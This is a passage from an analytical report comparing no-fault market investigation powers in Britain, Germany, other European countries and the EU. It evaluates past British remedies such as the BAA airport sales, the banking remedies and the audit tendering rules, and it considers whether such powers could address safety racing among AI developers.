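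The CMA can use these powers only for the purposes in section 138, so a testing duty would have to remedy an adverse effect on competition or the resulting harm to customers. A duty that only protected third parties would be unlawful, even if it fell within the wording of paragraph 10. Paragraph 20 does allow an order to contain anything the person making it considers appropriate for national security, which is currently the only public interest ground on which a minister can intervene in a market investigation.

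Firms can agree to more than the CMA could order, because section 164 provides that Schedule 8 does not limit what an undertaking may contain. A developer could promise tests and full outside audits, and might well do so if the alternative were a forced sale. The CMA can accept undertakings before making any finding, for example instead of making a reference. But its bargaining power comes from the prospect of an order, which it can impose only if it finds an adverse effect on competition.

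### The separate regime for powerful digital firms

Britain has a second no-fault power that is easy to confuse with market investigations. Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, the CMA can regulate a company that it has designated as having strategic market status (SMS) in a digital activity. Broadly, the company must have substantial and entrenched market power, hold a position of strategic significance, and pass a turnover test. The CMA can designate a company only after an SMS investigation.

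A current example is the CMA's investigation of Microsoft's business software, which opened on 14 May 2026 and is the fourth since the regime began in January 2025, according to SCL's *CMA launches strategic market status investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026). The software includes Windows, Word, Excel, Teams and increasingly Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The CMA's invitation to comment, *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem*, raises the possibility that Microsoft makes it harder for customers to switch by bundling products, using default settings, or limiting how well its software works with rivals' software.

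As in a market investigation, the CMA does not have to accuse anyone of breaking the law. When it launched the Microsoft case, it stated that designation "does not assume wrongdoing". But the procedure is quicker than a market investigation, with a nine-month limit for a decision on designation, according to Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business*. The CMA's *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026) case page says it planned to gather evidence over the summer, publish a proposed decision in October and let Microsoft present its case in person in November. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published on 16 October, proposed designating Microsoft. The CMA has until 13 February 2027 to make its final decision.

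Once the CMA has designated a company, it can impose conduct requirements, which are rules written for that company, or make a pro-competition order. Better Regulation's *Pro-competition orders* (2024) explains that such an order can contain nearly everything that an order after a market investigation can, because it uses the powers in Schedule 8. But the digital regime covers only companies that the CMA has designated, one at a time, while a market investigation order can cover the whole market.

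The two regimes can deal with related problems. The CMA has held a market investigation into cloud services. In March 2026 it set out a package of actions covering both cloud and business software (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft announced changes to give cloud customers more choice, though by October the CMA thought further action could improve that choice.

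The digital regime is weak against racing between AI developers, because a developer that cuts its testing for fear of being overtaken may not have entrenched market power. If the CMA could designate only the leading developer, a rule that slowed that developer's releases would give the others a chance to catch up but no reason to test more carefully.

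## How Germany, its neighbours and the EU have worded the power

Germany sets a higher threshold for intervention than Britain, where even a modest adverse effect on competition can lead to an order. Under section 32f of Germany's competition act, the Bundeskartellamt (the Federal Cartel Office) can impose remedies on law-abiding firms only where there is a "significant and continuing malfunctioning of competition". It can then order almost anything that would help, whereas the CMA has to choose from the list in Schedule 8.

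Section 32f took effect in November 2023. Until then, the Bundeskartellamt had to find a breach of German or European competition rules before it could order remedies. In *Stellungnahme Schweitzer*, a statement to the German parliament on the bill, the law professor Schweitzer called the section an upheaval in the system. Schweitzer had earlier advised the European Commission on how to design a similar power for the whole EU.

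### What counts as a malfunctioning

The original text of section 32f appears in Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen und anderer Gesetze* (2023), the official gazette. It gives four examples of a malfunctioning:

- one firm has power over its customers or suppliers
- something restricts firms from entering, leaving or expanding, or restricts customers from switching
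- firms behave alike or coordinate
- links between firms at different stages of production cut rivals off from supplies or customers

Two petrol stations that match each other's prices would fit this list. A market for AI models might also fit if a few cloud companies control the computing power that developers need. A market in which developers compete so hard that they skimp on testing does not obviously fit, although the list is not exhaustive.

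The Bundeskartellamt should also weigh seven factors, including the number and size of the firms, how fast the market changes, and the prices, choice and quality on offer. Safety could count as part of quality, but only as evidence of how well competition works.

A malfunctioning is "continuing" if it has lasted three years or occurred repeatedly, and nothing indicates that it will probably disappear within the next two years. This test makes sense for petrol or banking, where the same firms sell much the same product for decades. In frontier AI, a developer could argue that the market had different leaders and products three years ago, so today's problem is new. The authority's best reply would be that the problem recurs with each generation of models.

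### From merger notices to break-ups

The Bundeskartellamt must start with a sector inquiry, or market study. It can open one if circumstances suggest that competition in Germany may be restricted or distorted. The inquiry should take no more than 18 months and must end in a published report. Any order should follow within another 18 months. An order on frontier AI could therefore take three years even if the authority met both targets, about as long as a British case that begins with a market study.

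The Bundeskartellamt can hold separate inquiries into breaches of consumer law, but Section 32f does not apply after them. For example, an inquiry into whether AI companies mislead their users could not lead to remedies under Section 32f.

The mildest measure lets the Bundeskartellamt require a company to notify it of acquisitions in the sector for three years, including many that would normally be too small to need approval. There must be objective signs that future mergers could significantly impede competition in the sector. The duty applies only if the buyer has German sales of more than €50 million and the target more than €1 million. The usual threshold for the second company is €17.5 million, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Sector inquiries and remedies*. The authority can renew the duty three times, for up to 12 years in total.

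The Bundeskartellamt first used this measure against the Rethmann Group, which owns the waste company Remondis. As Clifford Chance's *German FCO imposes merger notification obligation on Rethmann Group* (2025) reports, the authority announced on 24 November 2025 that for the next three years Rethmann would need prior approval for acquisitions in non-hazardous household waste if the target earns more than €100,000 from that business. According to the law firm newsletter *Major Developments in German Competition Law in the Second Half of 2025* (SZA, 2026), the sector inquiry had found that Rethmann led the market nationally and regionally. The worry was that Rethmann could permanently weaken competition by buying small local rivals one at a time.

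Under German law, the authority normally cannot block a merger that would harm competition only in very small markets. That exception does not apply to mergers notified under such an order, which matters in waste collection because many markets are local.

The Rethmann order reveals little about the wider power, though it is sometimes counted as Germany's first market investigation. The Bundeskartellamt did not have to find that competition was malfunctioning, and the order does not forbid any purchase. It came about 23 months after the inquiry ended, about five months past the statutory target. It was not yet final when SZA described it in January 2026.

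If competition is malfunctioning, the Bundeskartellamt can impose any behavioural or structural remedy needed to remove or reduce the problem. The act gives these examples:

- giving others access to data, interfaces, networks or other facilities
- rules on how firms in the market deal with each other
- a duty to establish open, transparent and non-discriminatory standards
- rules on contracts, including what information the parties must disclose
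- a ban on publishing information that helps firms to behave alike
- separate accounts or separate management for parts of a business

A safety standard for AI models, or a duty to give customers the results of an evaluation, would seem to fit on this list. But the remedy must be necessary to remove or reduce the malfunctioning of competition. Unlike British law, the German act does not let the authority leave competition as it is and remedy only the harm to customers.

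The Bundeskartellamt can order a break-up only as a last resort, and only against a firm that dominates a market or that it has designated as having paramount significance across markets, a status meant for the largest digital companies. It must expect the break-up to remove or considerably reduce the malfunctioning of competition, and it must show that other remedies are impossible, would be less effective, or would burden the firm more.

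The act also limits what the owner can lose. An auditor values the business, and the owner has to sell only if the price is at least half of that valuation. If the price is below the valuation, the owner receives half the difference. For example, if the valuation is €400 million, an owner who sells for €350 million receives another €25 million, and one whose best offer is €190 million can keep the business. If the owner acquired the business through an approved merger, the authority generally cannot order its sale until ten years after the approval.

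These safeguards partly address the complaint that a forced sale can cost an innocent firm more than a fine would, but they don't protect a firm that has to obey an expensive behavioural order.

### The fuel case

The Bundeskartellamt opened its first case under the wider power in March 2025, after a sector inquiry into refineries and fuel wholesalers. Its concern resembles that of the two petrol stations, but one stage earlier in the supply chain. SZA's *Major Developments in German Competition Law in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains that the authority focused on Argus Media and S&P Global, which sell detailed, current fuel price information that could make collusion between wholesalers more likely.

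Neither company sells fuel, so the case is a useful test of how far an authority can reach beyond the firms that compete in a market. The Bundeskartellamt halted the case in April 2026 after a Düsseldorf court suspended its requests for information from the two companies, and the authority's president called the delay "very regrettable" (MLex, *German watchdog stalls fuel investigation after court ruling*, 2026). The Federal Court of Justice will hear the dispute on 23 February 2027 (Schebitz, *BGH prüft Auskunftspflicht im Kraftstoffgroßhandel*, 2026). By then the case will be nearly two years old, and the authority will still not have decided whether competition is malfunctioning.

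### What Germany changed in April 2026

While the fuel case was in court, parliament loosened section 32f, the law behind the case. After the war in Iran pushed up fuel prices, the governing parties introduced a package of measures on 17 March 2026. Most of the package concerned fuel, including a rule that petrol stations may raise their prices only once a day, at noon, but its changes to section 32f apply to every sector.

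The new wording is in Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Einführung eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung von Kraftstoffpreisen* (2026). It compares with the old wording as follows:

| | From November 2023 | Since 1 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | a formal finding of a malfunctioning, then a decision on remedies | one decision covering both |
| Firms that can receive an order | those that contributed substantially to the malfunctioning through their conduct and their importance for the market's structure | no such condition |
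| A firm's market position | the authority had to consider it when choosing firms and remedies | no express duty |
| Other competition powers | had to appear unlikely to end the malfunctioning effectively and permanently | must appear unlikely to be sufficient |
| The malfunctioning | significant and continuing | unchanged |
| Break-up | last resort | unchanged, but without the contribution test |

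The most important change removes the contribution test. According to the bill's explanatory notes, published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, such a test does not suit a power meant to protect market structure, and the strict conditions for finding a malfunctioning and the rules on choosing a remedy protect firms well enough.

This is consistent with no-fault intervention. If the market is the problem, it is odd to exempt a firm for not doing enough to cause it. The change would also matter for AI, because an order against racing would work only if it bound every leading developer, including one that had tested its models thoroughly and never rushed a release. Under the 2023 wording, that developer could have replied that it had not contributed to the problem, a defence the statute no longer provides.

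It may have other defences, however. Rengier and Preetz (2026), in *Tackling High Fuel Prices*, point out that the Bundeskartellamt must still read the section in line with constitutional and EU principles, including proportionality. They also cite German scholars who see a limit in EU law. An EU regulation lets member states apply stricter competition rules than the EU's own to a single firm's conduct, but arguably not to a market's structure. If that is right, it is a problem for every EU country with such a power.

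The published text still requires the Bundeskartellamt to consider whether its other powers would be enough, but no longer includes the words "effectively and permanently". The authority might therefore find it slightly harder to dismiss an ordinary case that would bring only partial or temporary relief. Rengier and Preetz, who advised a major oil company while the bill was going through parliament, also write that the authority no longer has to consider its other powers, contrary to the published text.

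Merging the two stages should save time, because firms can no longer appeal first against the finding and then against the remedy. According to the notes, a court can still review both parts of the decision. But an appeal still suspends the order, so a firm can delay complying until the appeal ends.

Parliament made these changes quickly. Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Energie* (2026) records that a committee heard six experts on 20 March and approved the bill five days later without changing the proposed wording of section 32f. The Bundestag passed the bill the next day. The 2023 version had taken 14 months, and Rengier and Preetz say it changed significantly after experts commented on it.

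German business associations objected to the speed of the 2026 rewrite and to the power itself. In *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2603270069*, they argued that only an elected legislature should restrict what firms may do, and that parliament should repeal section 32f. Their case is stronger against the 2026 version than the 2023 one, because the authority can now choose from a wider group of firms. But parliament has asked for a review after five years, and it has shown that it can rewrite the section in less than two weeks.

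The new version also applies to cases that were already open, including the fuel case if it resumes. Beyond fuel, the Bundeskartellamt could in theory use it in household waste and electric car charging points, where it has also completed sector inquiries since the power began. It would need a new inquiry before it could act on frontier AI.

### Greece, Italy and the Nordic countries

Copenhagen Economics compares the conditions under which other authorities can open a case. The figures are for January 2026:

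| Country | Condition for opening a case | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | the usual tools of competition law cannot deal with a lack of effective competition | 3 |
| Iceland | circumstances or conduct prevent, limit or affect competition to the detriment of the public interest | 1 |
| Italy | trade, prices or other circumstances suggest that competition may be impeded, restricted or distorted | 3 |
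| Denmark | there are signs of conditions that weaken effective competition | 1 |
| Norway | conditions indicate that competition is significantly restricted or in danger of becoming so | 0 |

The consultancy relied on machine translations, so small differences in phrasing may mean nothing. The Italian condition also applies only to starting a sector inquiry, which must come before any remedy.

Some of the differences affect when an authority can open a case. Greece makes the gap in existing law the reason for opening one, so its authority has to explain from the start why an ordinary prosecution would not be enough. Norway's wording also covers competition that is only in danger, which would suit a fast-moving market better than Germany's requirement that a problem has lasted or kept recurring. An authority with Norway's wording could investigate AI before one developer had pulled far ahead.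 But it would be investigating a danger to competition, which is different from the danger a model itself might pose.

The reach of such a power can grow without a new statute, as it did in Italy. In 2023 the Italian parliament granted the power for a single inquiry into air travel. In January 2024 the Council of State, which advises the government on legal questions, took the view that the power covered all sectors. The Italian authority has since opened cases on farm supply and school books.

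Sweden's version, the newest, does not include the forced sales that Germany allows as a last resort. According to Copenhagen Economics, the Dutch and Belgian authorities had not won political support like that of the Swedish authority by February 2026, though the consultancy thought the Netherlands might soon follow Sweden.

### The EU's New Competition Tool

The EU considered a power of its own in 2020. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment for a possible New Competition Tool* described two gaps in EU law that the Commission wanted to fill. The law could not stop a company that had market power but was not yet dominant from trying to monopolise a market. It was also poorly suited to dealing with a dominant company that used its position to expand into several neighbouring markets at once.

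The Commission put forward four options, which combined two choices. The tool could apply only to dominant companies or to any market whose structure threatened competition, and it could cover the whole economy or only certain sectors, such as digital ones. The broadest option, a tool based on market structure that covered every sector, was closest to the British power. A tool confined to dominant companies could not have dealt with the two petrol stations, or with several AI developers of similar size.

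The broad options raised a legal problem because the EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it. The Commission wanted to rely on Articles 103 and 114. Article 103 provides for rules that give effect to the EU's bans on restrictive agreements and abuse of dominance, but critics argued that a tool requiring no breach of either ban did not give effect to them. Article 114 allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the single market works properly, but in 2020 hardly any member state had such a law to harmonise. If neither article was enough, the EU would have needed Article 352, which requires every member state to agree.

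The objection based on Article 114 has since weakened. Germany, Italy, Denmark and Sweden have joined Greece in having such a power, and their conditions and remedies differ. A company that sells the same AI model throughout the EU could face a break-up in one country but not in another, which is the kind of difference harmonisation is meant to address.

Besides the legal question, the tool failed because it overlapped with the rules for very large online platforms that the Commission was drafting at the same time. Some of the 188 organisations and people who answered the Commission's questionnaire thought that markets could fail in any industry, but several said that the problem was especially prominent in digital ones. In December 2020, six months after launching both projects, the Commission merged them into its proposal for the Digital Markets Act, which rests on Article 114.

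That act provides for market investigations, but they are much narrower than the British kind. The Commission can use them to decide which companies count as "gatekeepers" between businesses and their customers, to update those companies' duties, and to design remedies when one of them systematically breaks the rules. They do not give the Commission a general power to fix markets that work badly.

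The wider idea has since come back. In a January 2024 resolution, the European Parliament called on the Commission to reassess the New Competition Tool. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, recommended such a tool in a report on Europe's competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He meant it for tacit collusion and for markets where consumers need more protection or where the economy depends on fragile supplies. Fragile supplies endanger the public as well as buyers, so this last use comes closer to a safety concern than most of the national laws do. Neither the resolution nor the report obliges the Commission to propose anything.

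### Competition as the common condition

The national laws differ on how serious a problem must be, how long it must have lasted and whether a break-up is possible, but all of them require a problem with competition. Section 32f would therefore not apply to a German developer that released a dangerous model in a fiercely competitive market, just as the Enterprise Act would not apply to a British developer in the same position.

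Iceland's condition is the only one in the table that mentions the public interest. Its wording appears to require the authority to show harm to the public as well as harm to competition. Whether it could cover safety depends on how closely the two harms have to be connected.

The German amendment is the best evidence of how firmly legislatures hold to this condition. With voters angry about fuel prices, parliament dropped a stage of the procedure and the contribution test within days, but it left the definition of a malfunctioning of competition in section 32f unchanged. It acted against high prices directly through a separate rule that covers only fuel. As SZA explains, the new section 29a forbids refineries and fuel wholesalers to abuse their market power by charging prices that unreasonably exceed costs.

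## What the remedies achieved

The evidence on whether these orders work is patchy and mostly British. The CMA published a full evaluation of the BAA airport sales in 2016. For most other remedies, the best source is the CMA's review of 33 old orders and undertakings, launched in January 2026. In that review, the CMA assessed whether each remedy was still appropriate, not whether it had ever worked.

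### The airport sales

The Competition Commission's official case record, *BAA airports market investigation*, dates the start of the investigation to 29 March 2007 and the final report to 19 March 2009. According to the CMA, BAA sold Gatwick in 2009, Edinburgh in 2012 and Stansted in 2013. BAA could choose whether to sell Edinburgh or Glasgow. The three big London airports did not have separate owners until six years after the investigation began, partly because BAA challenged the decision in court.

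The CMA's *BAA airports* (2016) evaluated the sales three years after the last of them. According to its timetable, officials gathered data, interviewed interested parties and visited sites. The consultancy ICF did the quantitative work and published it as *Evaluation of the 2009 Competition Commission's BAA airports market investigation remedies* (2016). Passenger numbers at the airports grew more than at comparable airports, and service quality, investment and innovation improved, according to City AM's *CMA says BAA breakup shows how competition leads to benefits*.

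The comparison with other airports matters because air travel was recovering from a recession at the time. Suppose that passenger numbers rose by 20% at an airport BAA had sold and by 12% at similar airports elsewhere. The recovery would explain the 12%, so the sale could have caused at most the other eight percentage points. It might have caused less, because one airline's decision to base more aircraft at the airport could account for part of the difference.

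A sale also gives the airport both a new owner and a rival that used to be a sister company. An energetic new owner might have improved Gatwick even without competition from Heathrow, but the Commission's case for the break-up was based on competition. Fares are even harder to interpret, because airlines set them and the airport's charges are only one of an airline's costs.

A shortage of runway capacity also limited competition between the airports, because an airport with no free slots can't take flights from its neighbour. The CMA thought that further gains depended on easing this shortage.

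Gatwick's owner commissioned a separate study, Oxera's *Evaluation of the Competition Commission's BAA airports market investigation* (2018), which compared the Commission's expectations about competition with what happened. Gatwick had an interest in the result because an airport that faces strong competition has a better case for light regulation.

Some later evidence comes from Aberdeen, another BAA airport. The Commission thought it too isolated for competition to work well, and did not order BAA to sell it. Instead, BAA promised to consult the airport's users about investment and to publish detailed accounts each year. The CMA's *Strategic review of markets remedies* (2026), a provisional decision from August, reports that the airport said hardly anyone read the accounts online and believed most of those who did were its own staff. Meanwhile Edinburgh, under a different owner since 2012,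 had begun to attract passengers from Aberdeen's core area.

Aberdeen airport supplied much of this evidence itself, and it wanted to be released from its undertakings. The decline of North Sea oil had also left it with fewer business and helicopter travellers, who are less willing to use another airport. But the CMA accepted that the sales had materially changed the competition Aberdeen faced, and in November it released the airport from both undertakings. Selling Edinburgh had reduced the need for Aberdeen to publish its accounts, though publishing them would probably not have reduced the need for the sale.

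### Retail banking and the customers who stayed

The banking remedies were meant to get customers to compare banks and switch. One of them required banks to publish, online and in branches, how willing their customers were to recommend them. When the CMA asked 11 banks how many people looked at these web pages, most reported average monthly visits in the hundreds. Four had more than 1,000 visits a month for personal accounts, and one had more than 1,000 for business accounts.

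Barclays cited research by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator, on people opening a new everyday account. Only 13% had used the published scores, while 50% had used price comparison websites. But even 13% might be enough to worry a badly run bank. Monzo, a newer bank, wanted to keep the scores because they gave customers a consistent and independent comparison.

Another remedy required banks to join an FCA research programme on messages that would prompt customers to shop around, and then to send the messages. By 2026, the programme had been inactive for years. Testing messages before imposing them was sensible, but it depended on a second regulator continuing the work.

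The share of personal customers who change bank each year has risen from around 3% in the CMA's 2016 report to around 6% now. At that rate, the average customer would switch about once every 17 years. Among small businesses, the share fell from around 4% to around 3%.

Switching rates may understate how much banking has changed, because many people now open a second account with a new bank and keep the old one. Lending to small businesses has also become less concentrated. Research by the state-owned British Business Bank, which the CMA cites, found that newer and specialist banks made 60% of this lending in 2025, up from about 50% in 2017. Smartphones and branch closures contributed to these changes, and the remedies may have too. The CMA's review did not try to separate their effects.

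The review did not cover open banking, the most ambitious part of the banking order. Open banking required the largest banks to let customers share their account data securely with other companies, so that one app can show balances at several banks or pay a bill straight from an account. The banks had to pay for the common technical standards, and several missed the January 2018 deadline. Millions of people now use services built on the system. Customers need to do less than they did with the published scores, because a company that wants their business has a reason to build something they will use. But the number of users does not prove that banks now charge less or compete harder for current accounts.

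Two less striking remedies lasted better. The Current Account Switch Service moves a customer's payments to the new bank and redirects any sent to the old account. It dates from 2013, before the banking investigation, but undertakings from 2017 require its operator to redirect payments for 36 months and to make the service better known. The operator offered to continue doing this voluntarily if the CMA released it from the undertakings. The CMA declined because no other rule would have required the operator to continue.

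The other is a duty to give customers their payment history when they close an account, so that they can prove their finances to a lender. Banks argued that customers could get the information in other ways. In August the CMA proposed to keep the duty, mainly because the FCA thought removing it might put some people off switching. The CMA published further proposals on the banking order on 16 November and has not yet made a final decision.

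### Loans, insurance and the limits of information

Payday loans are small, short-term loans at very high interest. The CMA found that lenders did not compete effectively on price because borrowers were in a hurry, did not shop around and often did not know what a loan would cost. Its 2015 order required online lenders to list their loans on a price comparison website, and all payday lenders to give customers a summary of what their borrowing had cost.

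In January of the same year the FCA had introduced much tougher rules. It limited daily interest and fees and capped the total cost at 100% of the amount borrowed, so a person who borrows £200 never has to repay more than £400. In 2017 the FCA reviewed the cap and found that its rules had led to cheaper loans and fewer customers with debt problems. Between 2016 and 2023 the number of firms offering high-cost short-term credit fell from 166 to 33, and the value of the loans fell from about £299 million to about £85 million.

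The CMA's order probably contributed little to the improvement. A comparison website is little help to someone who needs money by the evening, but a price cap still protects them. The cap's drawback is that lenders no longer find some people profitable, and those people may have nowhere else to borrow. Whether they are better or worse off depends on what they do instead.

Payment protection insurance covers loan repayments if the borrower falls ill or loses a job. Lenders sold it with the loan, when customers were thinking about the borrowing and had no rival policy to compare. The 2011 order required lenders to send customers an annual review of their policy and banned them from selling the insurance at the same time as the loan. About 12 million policies were in force in 2009, according to the CMA's review, whereas only around 1% of UK adults had one in 2024. The order was only one of several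 reasons for this decline, because lenders had also mis-sold the insurance on a huge scale and had to compensate customers.

The clearest failure was the remedy for extended warranties, which pay for repairs to televisions and washing machines after the guarantee runs out. A 2005 order imposed rules on how shops sold them. In a later market study, the Office of Fair Trading, then another of Britain's competition authorities, found that shops still made about two thirds of warranty sales and that few customers compared prices.

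It responded in 2012 with a second information remedy. Three retailers, Argos, Comet and the owner of Currys, promised to set up a website comparing their warranties. Comet stopped trading that December. By 2026 only one other retailer had chosen to join, few people visited the site, and Argos put the cost of running it at about £20,000 a year. The CMA ended both remedies in November.

The outcome was different in home credit, where agents deliver small cash loans and collect repayments at the borrower's door. The Competition Commission found that six lenders had about 90% of the market and that borrowers were insensitive to price. Its 2007 order included a comparison website, which the CMA dropped in 2024 as the market shrank and fewer people used it. But the order also gave borrowers better terms for repaying early, which can save them about 45 days' interest whether or not they compare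 lenders. In its 2026 review, the CMA removed duties to share data and provide information, but proposed to keep the repayment right because borrowers, many of them vulnerable, still benefit from it.

### Capping the price instead

After its energy investigation, the CMA used a more direct remedy, a price cap for households with prepayment meters. These households pay for gas and electricity in advance, and suppliers competed less for them than for other customers. The cap ran from April 2017 until the end of 2020, when the energy regulator's own cap replaced it.

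Like the FCA's cap on payday loans, the energy price cap worked without any effort by customers. But it left competition largely as weak as before, and a cap may give people less reason to look for a better deal. The authority also has to set the right level, because households save little if the cap is too high, and if it is too low, suppliers lose money on every customer and some will leave the market. This is easier in energy than in a new market because regulators have decades of practice in estimating what it costs to supply a home.

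### Company audits

The audit case is the closest precedent for testing AI models. An auditor checks a company's accounts mainly for the benefit of shareholders, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that asks awkward questions may lose the client. Shareholders find it hard to tell a thorough audit from a careless one, and may learn the difference only after the company has collapsed.

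The Office of Fair Trading referred the market in October 2011, and the Competition Commission reported in October 2013, according to the CMA. The Commission found several obstacles to competition:

- changing auditor took up managers' time, and companies did not want to leave a firm they trusted
- companies could not easily judge the quality of an audit in advance
- mid-sized audit firms struggled to win large clients
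- executives could influence how auditors did their work and reported on it
- shareholders knew much less about audits than the audit firms did

The last two go beyond ordinary complaints about prices or choice. They concern whom the auditor works for.

The CMA, by then in charge of the remedies, made the *Statutory Audit Services Order 2014* (2014). The order required FTSE 350 companies, the 350 largest on the London stock market's main index, to invite competing bids for their audit at least every ten years. A company that had gone five years without inviting bids had to say when it next planned to and explain its decision. The order also gave more responsibility to the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the audit.

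The ten-year rule, as the CMA describes it, banned a company and an auditor from making an audit agreement unless the auditor had won a competitive tender within the last ten years. The order therefore made the agreement conditional on a procedure, but it did not regulate how auditors did their work. Nor did it require a change of auditor, because the existing firm could bid again and win.

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, gave the CMA these figures for 2026's review:

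| | Before | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| FTSE 350 companies whose auditor had served ten years or less | 50% (2012) | 81% |
| FTSE 350 audits by firms outside the four largest | 3% (2010) | 13% |
| Audits of all "public interest entities" by firms outside the four largest | 17% (2016) | 40% |

Public interest entities are a wider group that includes other listed companies, banks and insurers. Many of them are outside the FTSE 350, so the order did not apply to them, and the rise in their share, though the most striking number in the table, is hard to credit to it. Among the companies the order did cover, the four largest audit firms still did 87% of the audits a decade later. The increase in tendering is easier to credit to the order, though company law also contributed by requiring regular tendering and changes of auditor since 2017.

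None of these figures measures audit quality. The CMA's *Statutory audit services market study* (2019) still found serious concerns about quality five years after the order, when the collapse of several large companies had made people angry about their auditors. The CMA recommended separating audit from consulting work within the largest firms and having two firms audit most large companies jointly. As the UK government's *Government Response* explains, the CMA also proposed that a new regulator scrutinise audit committees to make them more accountable. The 2014 order had given these committees more responsibility.

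Tendering makes auditors compete to please whoever picks the winner. Bidders will offer thoroughness to a committee that badly wants to find hidden problems, but more competition may make audits worse if the committee wants a cheap and quiet one. The order changed how often companies chose an auditor, but the audited company still chose and paid the auditor, as a developer does when it hires an outside evaluator to test its model.

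The CMA revoked the order in November 2026. In August it had given two reasons, that competition had significantly improved and that company law now had a similar effect. Both reasons are fair, but company law doesn't cover one group that the order did. Private companies that join the FTSE 350 without having held a tender in the last ten years no longer have to hold one immediately.

### What the 2026 review can prove

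On 4 November, the CMA (2026) published its decision on 31 of the 33 remedies. It removed 23 (nine orders and 14 undertakings), varied two and kept six. It has yet to decide on retail banking and motor insurance. All 31 outcomes match the proposals in the August provisional decision, which gives the CMA's reasons.

The legal test is whether a change of circumstances has made a remedy inappropriate, so the 74% figure does not measure the share of remedies that failed. An order that fixed its market and one that had no effect can both be out of date by that test, and the CMA did not have to say which orders had worked. The CMA also chose the 33 remedies, leaving others out, for a review that it said was meant to ease the burden on thousands of businesses.

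Many of the remedies were simply old. Fourteen of the 23 came from the public interest regime of 1973, including undertakings on ice cream and animal waste. Of the 16 remedies under the Enterprise Act, the CMA removed nine. Its reasons fall roughly into these groups:

| Main reason for removal | Examples |
|---|---|
| Competition had improved | company audits, franking machines |
| The market had shrunk and regulation had tightened | store cards, payment protection insurance, payday loans |
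| Hardly anyone used what the remedy provided | the warranty website, Aberdeen's accounts |
| The remedy no longer applied to anything | undertakings from a cement research body that had passed its database to another organisation |

Franking machines, which print postage on business letters, are the best candidate for a quiet success. Two manufacturers had controlled both sales and repairs. Undertakings from 2005 stopped them from tying customers to their own ink and services, and limited the conditions that Royal Mail could impose on independent repairers. Royal Mail now lists 23 independent repair firms, where the original investigation had found none. But the market shrank as it became competitive, because the number of letters fell from a peak of 20 billion a year in 2004/5 to 6.3 billion in 2024/25.

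The problems with store cards, which are credit cards for use in particular shops, faded mainly because people stopped using the cards. The Competition Commission had counted about 11.4 million active accounts. In 2024 some 6.3 million adults still held a card, but banks said that few of the cards were in use. The 2006 order still required NewDay, a lender that had stopped issuing new store cards, to print specified information on every statement.

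Removing an old remedy can also leave a gap in the law. A 1987 order stopped tour operators from punishing travel agents who offered customers extras such as free insurance. The agents' trade body worried that the ban on anti-competitive agreements might not cover an agent who sells on an operator's behalf. The CMA acknowledged that it probably would not, but did not consider the gap material, partly because people now book most holidays online or by phone and the practice is no longer widespread.

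### The remedies that the CMA kept

Households far from the gas network often heat their homes with liquefied gas from a tank in the garden. Four suppliers once provided 90% of this gas in Great Britain. When a household changed supplier, the old company would remove its tank and the new one would install a similar one. Orders from 2008 and 2009 let the new supplier take over the existing tank and set a standard procedure for the transfer.

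Calor, one of the companies bound by these orders, asked the CMA to keep them. It argued that they had made switching easier and that removing them would weaken price competition. A large supplier may favour rules it has already paid to comply with, and the review contains no figures on how many households now switch. Still, companies rarely ask to remain regulated, and the orders should work because they address an obvious obstacle to switching, the difficulty of moving a gas tank.

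The CMA also kept an order that makes bus companies let rivals use their bus stations on fair terms. An independent expert can settle disputes, but nobody has asked the expert to do so since 2012. This could mean that the order has no effect, or that companies comply because the expert is there. Among the companies that have to open their stations, First Bus wanted to keep the order and Go-Ahead wanted to end it.

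### Vets

The newest British remedies concern vets. The CMA had been looking at the market since September 2023, according to its *What veterinary businesses and vets need to do*, and published its final report in 2026. Pet owners therefore waited more than two years for a decision, and making the order usually takes another six months.

The remedies fall into six groups, one of which requires veterinary practices to give customers general information, such as ownership and prices. It is too early to know whether the remedies work. The record of other information remedies gives some reason for doubt, because the owner of a sick dog, like a payday borrower, has little time to compare prices. Published prices are more likely to help with vaccinations and other routine care.

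### How much is it all worth?

The CMA estimates that all its work on markets benefits consumers by about £1.7 billion a year. It estimates how much each intervention should save customers and for how long, adds up the savings, and averages them over several years. Much of the estimate relies on forecasts the CMA makes when it intervenes.

Suppose ten million people each pay £100 a year for a service, and the CMA expects a remedy to cut the price by 5%. The estimated benefit is £50 million a year. If the price falls by only 1%, customers save £10 million, but the estimate will stay at £50 million unless somebody checks. A few large cases can also make up most of the total. That total may be a reasonable guide to whether the work is worth its cost overall, but it is very weak evidence of whether banks' published scores or the warranty website helped anyone.

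### Burdensome, ineffective, or both

Businesses complain that these remedies cost too much and restrict how they communicate with customers. NewDay told the CMA that complying with the store card order cost more than the size of the remaining market could justify. Insurers and banks objected that detailed rules on wording stopped them from presenting information in ways that customers might find more engaging. The CMA has some sympathy with these complaints, and the government proposals it described in February 2026 include measures to ensure that remedies remain necessary and proportionate.

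The critics' other complaint is that the remedies do not work, whatever they cost. £20,000 a year is a trivial sum for Argos, but it is wasted if almost nobody visits the website. The critics have the stronger case where a remedy relied only on publishing information.

Defenders can point to BAA, the more frequent audit tenders and the gas tanks. They can also point out that almost every request to remove a remedy came from the companies that had to comply with it. The FCA repeatedly warned that its own rules did not contain the same protections. For payday loans and insurance, the CMA relied on the FCA's Consumer Duty, a general requirement that financial firms help customers make informed decisions, although the FCA said the duty was less specific than the orders. It will take some years to learn whether the duty protects customers as well as the orders did.

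### Which remedies worked

The remedies with the best record changed what firms could do or what customers were entitled to, without relying on customers to change their habits. Separate airport owners had a reason to compete for airlines from the day they took over. A household could keep its gas tank when it switched supplier, and a home credit borrower who repaid early got the rebate automatically. Publishing information worked least well where people were in a hurry, did not care much or could more easily look elsewhere.

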